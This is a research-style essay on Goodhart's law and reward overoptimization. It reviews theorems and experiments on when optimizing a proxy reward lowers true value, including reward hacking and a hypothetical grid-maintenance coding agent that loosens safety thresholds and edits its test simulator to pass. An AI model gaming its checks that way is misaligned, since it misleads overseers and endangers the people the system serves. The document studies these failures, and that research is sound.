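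Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition for unlimited loss, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of V, the set of states that the cost function allows and that are at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction takes you out of the set, because either the cost function rules the state out or V falls too low. The condition holds if and only if, for every proxy of this kind and any attribute it leaves out, optimization can push V below any given level when the floor on that attribute is low enough.

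One of Neth's two objections is that Compactness is too weak to show that anything bad will happen, because the harm depends on the floor being low enough. His example satisfies Compactness, yet someone who starts from x = y = 2 ends up better off, because y can't go below zero. If y could fall to −10, the same maximization would bring V down to about −5.7, and the optimizer would destroy ten units of y for an extra 0.07 units of x. So the theorem describes what happens if things can get very bad, but not whether they can. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) similarly wrote that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad.

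The other complaint is that Compactness is too strong, since it excludes any V with a lower limit. Neth converts x + y to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)). This ranks all the states just as before, and maximizing x leads to the same poor corner. But every possible state now has a V above 0, including states with y at minus a million, so the set is not compact. Surely proxy optimization doesn't become safe just because V has a lower limit.

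Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions.

- Minimal Balance: in every possible state where V is at its maximum, at least one feature that the proxy leaves out is above its lowest value.
- Actual Balance: some feature that the proxy leaves out is above its lowest value today, and every possible state in which it is at its lowest is worse than today.

Maximizing the proxy pushes every feature it leaves out to its lowest value, so Minimal Balance implies that the proxy's maximum is not the best state. The failure could still be of any grade, including benign. Actual Balance implies that the proxy's maximum is worse than the present state, so it implies strong failure. In the two-feature world, Minimal Balance always holds. Actual Balance holds if you start from x = y = 3, since no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if you start from x = y = 2.

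Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy measures only some of the features, and a fair settlement would be unlikely to leave all the others with nothing. He supports Actual Balance with the example of a university department that counts publications. The department might benefit from publishing many more papers that are slightly less significant, but publishing any number of papers with no significance would leave it worse off than it is now.

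Actual Balance is plausible for many proxies, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem establishes where the optimizer ends up, and the condition adds that every such place is worse than here. Anyone who uses it against a particular proposal has to say which missing feature matters that much, which is better than saying that all proxies break. Under Neth's conditions, the objector's case also holds when the proxy isn't one of the valued things. If V is x alone and someone maximizes y because the two have gone together so far, the theorem still implies that x falls to its minimum, provided x and y compete for resources.

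### Can an optimizer pull valued things apart?

The model assumes that the robot can reach any state the budget allows. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review mentions a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings, and this assumption is a good reason to raise it.

Many things people value go together in all the states that are easy to reach. A department that wants more publications will hire capable people, buy equipment and protect research time, all of which also improve the papers. Publishing more without any of that quality takes a cleverer scheme, such as a network of friendly journals that will publish weak papers. An optimizer also chooses actions rather than states, and it has far fewer kinds of action than the world has features, so each action changes many features together. The more valued things the proxy covers, the harder it is to raise all of them while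 damaging the rest.

This suggests a version of Neth's example in which the optimizer can't move x and y more than a certain distance apart. The optimizer starts from x = y = 3, where V is 6, and maximizes x without restraint.

| Largest gap it can open between x and y | Final x | Final V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 1 | 3.74 | 6.47 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 5.30 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 4.47 |
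| No limit | 4.25 | 4.25 |

An optimizer that can open a gap of 1 leaves the principal better off, even though it has pushed a crude proxy as far as it can. With a gap of 2 the principal is no worse off, and beyond that the proxy does harm. So for a given level of capability, a proxy is good enough if its error is within some margin, and that margin shrinks as capability grows. This would explain why people who use crude measures mostly avoid harm, and it is also why their record is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

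Whether AI systems will outgrow their proxies then depends on whether they get better at separating things that used to go together faster than methods for learning proxies from human feedback improve. Both may be improving for the same reasons, and nobody has good measurements of either rate. Consumer markets could offer hints, since firms optimize for sales and ratings, and one could ask how far the winning products have drifted from what buyers would want if they knew everything about them. In some settings the range has a fixed limit. A program that plays the video game Breakout for points can't leave the game, and inside it a high score and good play stay close together even at a superhuman level.

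There are two objections to taking comfort from this. A system that searches for high U benefits from any way of separating U from whatever holds it back, so it will tend to look for the skill that widens the gap. It can also do damage without pushing the missing features to their minimum, by setting them to whatever value is convenient, and most values of, say, the oxygen content of the air are bad for people. However, the model makes trade-offs unavoidable by assuming that every attribute uses up limited resources. Real optimizers often find improvements that require no trade-off, and V can keep rising with U until those run out.

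### What the fear assumes about human values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the principal wants more of every attribute. If someone in Neth's world values x and dislikes y, so that their goal is x − y, then maximizing x raises the value of that goal from 0 to 4.25, close to the maximum possible. Since x is halfway between x + y and x − y, it is an equally good proxy for both. These two goals correspond to V and 2U − V in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, with x as the proxy U. The assumption that more of every attribute is better rules out goals like x − y.

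Suppose the owner of a nail factory wants nails and uses the number of straight pieces of metal as a proxy. A powerful optimizer would convert the world's metal into straight pieces, few of them nails. If the owner's goal were instead twice the number of straight pieces minus the number of nails, the result would be even better than the proxy indicated. Nobody has that goal, so nobody worries about proxies that do better than expected. The fear of proxies therefore already reflects some knowledge of human goals, namely that they are the kind that are served badly when a simple proxy is pushed to an extreme.

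An agent could in principle use that information. If it knows that pursuing U to the limit would leave its principal worse off than some default course of action, it can discard every candidate for V that implies otherwise. Its best guess at V is then no longer U, so it will not simply maximize U. But this is of limited help. If the remaining candidates have little in common, the agent can choose a slightly different extreme plan, and discarding the other candidates gives it no information about that plan.

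One commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* tries to derive the fear of optimizing proxies from very weak assumptions. If you choose a proxy at random from all those that have correlated with your goal in your past experience, it will almost certainly not correlate with the goal near the proxy's optimum. This seems right about most possible proxies, but designers don't choose at random. And a lack of correlation is only weak failure, in which the optimizer's efforts do no more good than chance. To reach strong failure, the argument must also assume that people already have a good deal of what they value, and that whatever the optimizer is after competes with it.

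## Measuring how hard a proxy is optimized

Whether a proxy does harm depends on how hard someone optimizes it. We have measured this differently in each example so far, by the size of a pool, the height of a threshold, or how far apart an optimizer can push x and y. The objection's third premise is that a capable AI system will optimize its proxy very hard. Without a common measure, we can't tell whether "very hard" is past the point where a particular proxy breaks.

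### Bits and nats

Picking the best of n options is log₂ n bits of selection, so the best of 1,000 is about 10 bits. That works if there is a pool to count. Training an AI system usually involves no pool. Each step makes some outputs a little more likely and others a little less, and researchers measure the total change with KL divergence. If an output x had probability Q(x) before training and has probability P(x) afterwards, then

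KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each output, averaged over the outputs the trained system produces. It is zero if training changed nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a school gives its scholarship to a random pupil from the top thousandth by score. Each of those pupils is 1,000 times as likely to get it as in a lottery, so the KL divergence from the lottery is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which equals 10 bits. Giving it to the best of 1,000 randomly chosen pupils is slightly weaker selection, because there is a 37% chance that none of them is in the top thousandth. The KL divergence is then

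log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. To derive this, give every possible option a rank u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A random option is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the best of n.

The formula assumes no two options are identical, but a language model often gives the same answer twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a bound that covers this case. For a model with two equally likely answers, the bound implies the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, even with a million samples.

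### Search, distance and reach

"Strong" optimization can mean that a process compares many options (search), that its result lies far from ordinary behaviour (distance), or that it can change a large part of the world (reach). Bits measure search and KL divergence measures distance, but reach has no standard unit.

Sampling the two-answer model a million times is 20 bits of search, but it shifts the distribution of outputs by at most one bit. Conversely, someone could retrain a model to answer every question in Latin, which would move it far from where it started without selecting for any score. A chess program examines millions of positions and plays moves that no human would, but it can only change the position of the pieces. A central bank committee deciding whether to raise interest rates or hold them makes a one-bit choice between two ordinary actions, but its decision affects everyone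 with a mortgage.

Searching through more options makes the regressional effect larger, while moving further from the cases where the proxy tracked the goal brings on the extremal effect. Catastrophe also requires an optimizer that can affect much of the world. A chess program with a badly chosen proxy will only lose games, because it can't affect anything else.

If a defender of the objection says that school districts don't optimize hard enough to be counterexamples, the claim has to be about how many options districts consider and how far those options are from current practice. A district decides how thousands of children spend their days, but it compares only a handful of policies, most of them close to what other districts already do. An AI system that differed from a district only in searching more options would be better at finding the weak points of its proxy, but the resulting damage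 would depend on what it controlled.

Formal work sometimes merges these. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents optimization pressure by a single parameter and treats lowering it as constraining the agent's capabilities. It proves that, under one further condition, a proxy with only a little information about the true goal can still improve on the present if the constraints are tight enough. In practice it may be possible to tighten one constraint and leave another loose, as with the chess program.

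### The gold-model experiment

Finding where a proxy breaks requires measuring the true goal throughout optimization. If the true goal is human approval, that takes a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. Its scores served as V. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to text prompts. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model then served as the proxy U for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

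The experimenters optimized the language model in two ways. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For each method, they fitted a curve to the gold scores as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, with the original model's average score set to zero. The rest of the table is calculated from the formulas for these two curves.

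| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Peaks at d = | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/4b | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Returns to zero at d = | a/b | e^(a/b) |
| KL divergence there, compared with the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

The constants a and b are positive and depend on the proxy and the method. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − 2bd for best-of-n and a − b − b log d for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the peak is at distance a/2b, which a caption in the paper mislabels as the maximum gold score. If best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, roughly the best of 150 samples, the whole gain disappears at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples.

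Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the scores well when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning is less well supported. It is infinitely steep at d = 0, which is implausible, and they chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. Both formulas fall without limit as d grows, so taken literally they predict strong failure for every proxy in the experiment, but at distances well beyond the data.

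The paper includes the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest for one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55. Single questions are much noisier than the averages, but the gold model gave the pothole answer a higher score than the sponge, so it is also an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

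"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also points out that independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such error the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. The paper attributes the fall mostly to the extremal effect, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Heavy-tailed independent error could also make the gold score rise and then fall under best-of-n, but never below zero, the original model's average. If the gold score did fall below zero under best-of-n, the proxy's error would have to depend on the quality of the answer.

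The experiment also showed that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to go past it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked higher. Training changes a model in some ways that have nothing to do with the reward, and these changes add to the KL divergence. So we can interpret a KL divergence of, say, 10 nats only if we also know which method produced it.

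### What moves the peak

In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a "hack" (0.4) 2% of the time. The proxy ranks the hack highest, then the good answer, then the mediocre one, so best-of-n returns the hack whenever it is among the n samples. The last column of the table is for a hack that is 100 times rarer.

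| Best of | Average quality, hack in 2% of answers | Average quality, hack in 0.02% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.881 |
| 11 | 0.800 | 0.899 |
| 20 | 0.734 | 0.898 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.890 |
| 1,800 | 0.400 | 0.749 |

With the common hack, quality peaks at 4 samples and is lower than with no selection from 19 samples on. With the rare hack, quality peaks at 11 samples and selection does harm only from about 1,800. Both proxies eventually break in the strong sense, but always taking the best of 100 samples would give much better quality than no selection with the rare hack and worse quality with the common one.

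The same thing happens with trained reward models. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies led to higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same across proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as parameter count grew. Since a/b appears in an exponent, a small fall in b moves the peak a long way. If a stays the same and a/b rises from 2 to 2.5, the peak moves from about 7 nats to about 20 and becomes about a third higher.

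More data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They show that in a simplified model, where the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, the gain over the original model is at most

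σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With little optimization, K is the smaller term and the gain can grow as its square root. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), allowing more KL divergence no longer raises the best possible gain. If p is not too small, squaring the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million, therefore roughly doubles the useful KL divergence and raises the best possible gain by about 40%.

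The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew in proportion to √log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M fitted almost equally well, and slightly better with noisy labels, so the precise form is uncertain, but the peak clearly grows very slowly with data. The experiments tested the height of the peak, not its position, and did not train a model by reinforcement learning.

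Retraining the proxy also moves the peak, although the proxy is then no longer fixed. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that if developers train a new reward model after each of k equal stretches of training, the final score would be d(a − b log d + b log k), which peaks k times as far out and k times as high. This assumes that a and b never change and that the distances from each stretch add up to d.

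*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model. With one round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. With four rounds it stayed positive, and the best approach was to train the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far. But the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, which the formula doesn't predict, and a little overoptimization remained however the data and models were combined. This is an indirect test of the formula, because the paper's most reliable method restarts from the original language model each round instead of continuing from the last one. When training continued from a model already past its peak, the model often failed to recover.

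Gao and colleagues optimized language models (the "policies") of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a proxy and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with the larger one gaining less. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a more mixed result in creative writing. Its proxies are language models that compare two stories and write a verdict. When the proxies reasoned before the verdict, a policy of 8 billion parameters peaked after about 130 training steps and one of 4 billion after about 320, while the smaller ones were still near their best when the run ended at about 460. When the proxies gave only the verdict, larger policies did better. These results don't strictly conflict with the earlier ones, because they are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence. But a developer who uses the same number of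 steps for every policy could train the largest past its peak.

### Why the true reward sometimes falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied worlds small enough to solve almost exactly. These were grids up to 14 squares on a side, grids with a cliff the agent may fall off, worlds with up to 512 states and random transitions, and branching trees. In each world they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, then built a series of proxies by blending more and more of the unrelated reward into the true one. They varied the optimization strength by changing how randomly the agent behaved. With no optimization it acts completely at random, and with full optimization it earns the highest proxy reward possible.

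In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, optimizing the proxy at full strength produced a lower true reward than some weaker level of optimization did. In the other four fifths, full optimization was as good for the true reward as any weaker level. The percentage depends on the mixture of worlds and proxies tested, so it doesn't transfer to other systems. It also counts any fall from the peak, however small, including falls that leave the agent far better off than acting at random.

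The explanation is geometric. An agent's behavior can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, and its total reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

Suppose a walker wants to get as far north-east as possible but has instructions to go east. Every 100 metres she walks east takes her 71 metres further north-east. Then she meets a fence that runs mostly south and slightly east. She can still follow her instructions by walking along it, but every 100 metres takes her 50 metres east and 87 metres south, which loses 26 metres of progress north-east. If the fence ran mostly north instead, following the same instructions would still help her.

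The true reward can therefore start to fall only once the agent reaches a boundary, and whether it does depends on the boundary's orientation. The smaller the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, the fewer boundaries can turn the agent in a direction that lowers the true reward. Progress on the proxy also slows at each boundary, as it did for the walker, and Karwowski and colleagues base an early-stopping rule on this slowdown. The same pattern appears in Neth's two-feature world, where V rises until the budget runs out and the optimizer starts to trade y for x. The explanation assumes that training always takes roughly the steepest path, which is an approximation even in these small worlds.

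### Curves without a peak

Quality also rises and then falls under direct alignment methods, in which developers train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The data therefore don't show which formula is right, even though the two differ on how far past the peak the gains run out. Neither formula can be right for every d, because both eventually give negative values and a win rate can't go below zero.

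The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in this kind of training, because the reward is itself a learned model. That is too strong if it means that quality must eventually fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n never does worse with more samples. The same paper credits Khalaf and colleagues with showing that selecting outputs at the time of use can lead to steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, depending on conditions.

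A proxy with limited data can also avoid the fall in gold score. In the simplified model of Aouad and colleagues, the ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected gold score given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has compared gets the average score. Optimizing this proxy harder eventually stops raising the gold score, but never lowers it. The gold score falls when a proxy overrates answers it has no data on.

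Two attempts to build proxies without that fault support this. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) penalizes outputs that the training data don't support, and reports that the gold score kept rising at KL divergences where an ordinary KL penalty no longer prevented overoptimization. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the proxy cautious about unfamiliar answers, and reports that a model trained without a KL penalty performed well despite ending up far from its starting point. So distance from the starting model doesn't by itself lower quality. Neither result rules out a peak in the gold score, which may lie further out than anyone trained.

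Raychev and colleagues also found no peak in the gold rating in one of their experiments. They weakened the force that holds the language model near its starting point by a factor of 50, and the weakest setting gave the highest gold rating. However, their gold model is a language model trained on Reddit votes, and its ratings may not reflect a decline that readers would notice. In one of their settings, 94% of the best-rated model's stories had the same opening line.

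The objection therefore can't assume that a peak exists or that a given system will go past it. This is also hard to find out in practice. The experimenters could check a gold score at any time, but developers who train on human preferences usually have only the proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which can mislead them. Raychev and colleagues found that a proxy that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Their proxies that reason before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size than those that give only a verdict, yet they trained worse writers in seven of eight matched settings. A follow-up check in two of those settings was inconclusive, with the verdict-only side winning 42 of 80 comparisons. The judge in that check came from the same model family as the gold model and the proxies, so the ranking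 may still partly reflect shared preferences. Even so, a developer who wants to know whether a system has passed its peak has to check the optimized system's outputs against something closer to the true goal than the proxy.

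## Formal arguments that any fixed proxy fails under enough optimization

Experiments can only show whether the tested proxies fail under enough optimization. A claim about every proxy needs a proof, and several theorists have tried to give one, or something close to it.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is so good that improving it could never make things worse. They work with policies, which are rules for choosing actions in each situation, and reward functions, which give points for actions. Each policy π then has an expected total reward, J(π). A pair of reward functions is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

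J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair consisting of a proxy J₁ and a true reward J₂ is unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises J₁ and lowers J₂.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives the robot a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's true reward are unhackable over the eight combinations of rooms it could clean. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' value can also be hackable. Giving one point per room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, respectively. It is hackable if they are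 worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the attic and bedroom together score more than the kitchen but are worth less.

The good cases disappear once the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. If every room is again worth 1 and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, a policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and has a true value of 1.9. A policy that cleans only the attic, every time, scores higher on the proxy, at 1, but has a true value of only 1.

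Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the set of policies includes every randomized policy, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same total reward. This follows from the geometry that Karwowski and colleagues used, where each reward function corresponds to a direction. Unless two directions coincide, some step gains on one and loses on the other. The walker who wants to go north-east but is told to go east makes progress east but loses progress north-east whenever she heads between south-east and due south.

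The impossibility result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room for small changes in any direction. But for any true reward and any finite list containing at least two policies that behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or copying the true ranking. You can find one by gradually rotating the true reward's direction towards one that would reverse the order of two policies, and stopping when a pair first ties.

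People and firms often choose from a short list, as a central bank committee does when it sets interest rates. A language model can adjust its probabilities continuously, so the negative result applies to it. But any one training run passes through a finite number of versions of the model. The outcome of that run depends on whether the proxy misranks those versions, which a developer can't learn from the theorems.

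Hackability also doesn't depend on how likely or how harmful the wrong step is. If a robot gets one point for each room it cleans, and the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, the proxy and the true goal form a hackable pair. Yet a robot that maximizes its points cleans all three rooms, which is the best possible result. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition even counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true goal, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which an optimizer of the proxy is unlikely to find.

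*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) gives a looser definition. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if maximizing it yields less true reward than a reference policy does. This is strong failure, with the reference policy as the baseline instead of no optimization. The paper also proves that this kind of hacking can't occur with the proxies its repair method produces, so a guarantee is possible under suitable assumptions.

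Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but their conclusion also requires that the optimizer be likely to take it. They also report that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice, with some care. By their reasoning, the reward for any narrow task is hackable when the true goal is everything people value. This applies to washing dishes as well as to running a company, so hackability alone doesn't distinguish dangerous proxies from harmless ones.

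### How many bits a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, addresses that missing step. Its main theorem is about how well a very capable agent will do on average when its objective judges it only by outcomes. Such an objective could reward a cure for cancer even if the designer had no idea how to find one. An objective can instead judge the agent's actions directly, for example by how closely they imitate a person's.

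In the model, each outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to the designer. The designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines.

- An uninformed policy reflects no knowledge of the world or of the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The expected value of the best such policy is the contemporary value, V₀.
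- An uninformed reward function has nothing to do with what the designer wants, but the agent pursues it with full knowledge of the world. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world into whatever happens to score highest. The best expected value from this is the primordial value, V̄, which they take to be close to zero.

They call performance catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold V† between the two baselines. This definition is looser than "a very large, irreversible loss". With the threshold at V₀, any shortfall from V₀ counts as catastrophic.

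Maximizing a random reward function can be worse than acting at random, because acting at random picks among policies, while optimizing picks among outcomes. Suppose that 999,000 of a million policies leave the world as it is, which has a value of 0.9, and that each of the other 1,000 leads to a different strange outcome with a value of 0. A random policy then has an expected value of about 0.9. A random reward function gives each of the 1,001 outcomes its own score, so the present world has one chance in 1,001 of scoring highest, and maximizing has an expected value of about 0.001. The earlier guarantee that selecting on pure luck does no harm on average doesn't apply here, because it assumed that every item has its own error, and these 999,000 policies share one.

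To avoid this, the proxy has to carry enough information about the designer's preferences. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is acceptable, and the designer wants an acceptable outcome at least half the time. Suppose also that there are a million equally likely worlds, that the agent can reach any given outcome in only one of them, and that the designer doesn't know which world is the real one. The proxy then has to work as a contingency plan with a million entries. An entry that always picked out an acceptable outcome would take about 10 bits. One that succeeds half the time takes about 4, so the proxy needs about 4 million bits. The general bound is

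bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible worlds, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coins that come up heads with the probabilities shown, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the value that the best uninformed reward function produces.

A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 4 million comparisons to get 4 million bits. That is 40 times as many as the gold model made for Gao and colleagues. If outcomes were a thousand times harder to reach, the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons.

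Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. To keep passing the tests, it edits the simulator. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch either loophole after seeing it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

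The paper estimates that specifying one outcome for such an agent, meaning a full record of everything it will observe, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the paper's derivation uses the information needed to pick out some acceptable outcome, rather than to write one down in full. That amount depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are. If one in a trillion is acceptable, it is about 40 bits. It reaches terabytes only if acceptable outcomes are rarer than one in two to the power of several trillion, and the paper doesn't argue that they are.

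The length of the plan is also doubtful. The theorem assumes that the values of outcomes are independent of one another, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value and p is the chance of reaching a group. An agent could bring about a year with no blackouts in almost any world, though it could hardly ever bring about one exact sequence of sensor readings. If a group is that easy to reach, p is close to 1 and the bound falls from millions of bits to a few.

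They respond that similar outcomes should be reachable in the same worlds, which would make a group no easier to reach than any one of its members. That seems wrong for a group as broad as "no blackouts". But an agent could avoid blackouts by cutting off half the customers, so the groups whose members have equal value must be narrower than that. The size of the bound depends on how much narrower they are, which nobody has estimated. Even a bound of a few bits would mean only that this theorem doesn't rule a proxy out, not that the proxy is safe.

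### Where real optimizers depart from the model

No person or firm keeps a proxy fixed forever. Marklund and colleagues expect updating to help because the designer can correct the agent while watching it, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from the world what the designer wants. Current AI training is an intermediate case, since developers often hold a reward model fixed for part of training and then build a new one for the next part or the next model.

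Nobody maximizes exactly or knows the environment completely. People and firms settle for options they can find, and developers usually stop training early or penalize the model for moving far from its starting point. After training, developers typically freeze the model, and it no longer explicitly optimizes anything. Marklund and colleagues note this and leave the question of when frozen models are safe to future work. Their claim that the results cover any objective from present-day AI development is therefore about the objectives and doesn't automatically extend to the models trained on them. These departures from the theorem's assumptions will probably shrink as systems become more capable, so the theorem may still be a guide to future systems.

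The near-zero value of arbitrary rearrangements depends on what the optimizer can reach, and no ordinary person or firm can rearrange the world. If V̄ + σ̄/2 were 0.4 instead of 0.001, with the threshold still at 0.5, each entry in the contingency plan would require about 0.03 bits instead of 4. The paper supports the near-zero value with the robot example but doesn't derive it, and the theorem's strength depends heavily on that value.

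The theorem also makes two less obvious assumptions. It takes the designer's preferences to be independent of which outcomes the world makes reachable, but people formed their preferences in this world and mostly want things it can provide. It also assumes that the proxy reflects nothing about the environment beyond what those preferences reveal, but a reward model that starts as a language model has already learned a great deal about the environment from text. A designer who knows roughly which world is the real one doesn't need to plan for the others. The paper came out in March 2026 and nobody seems to have published a reply, so it isn't clear how much of the bound would hold under more realistic assumptions.

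### Goldilocks' Law

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' Law. It replaces the exact maximizer with an agent that maximizes λ times expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. When λ is zero, the agent picks one of those policies at random. For larger λ, it multiplies each policy's probability by e to the power of λ times the policy's expected proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

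By the theorem, if the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, then for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero produce a higher expected value than V₀.

The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent noise, where a small η keeps the information within the budget. As λ increases from zero, value initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough positive λ always increases value, though the guaranteed gain may be tiny. If η is 0.1 and the starting policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the rate is 0.004, so a λ of 1 adds about 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1.

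This is a possibility result, like the theorem about hackable pairs, but it supports the opposite conclusion. It shows that optimizing some poor proxy with some degree of restraint would improve on the present. A designer who already has a proxy can't learn from this result whether it is such a proxy or what λ to use. Still, anyone who defends the objection with the bit bound has to accept that, in the same model, a proxy with almost no information about the goal can be worth optimizing a little.

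### From an unknown breaking point to a limit

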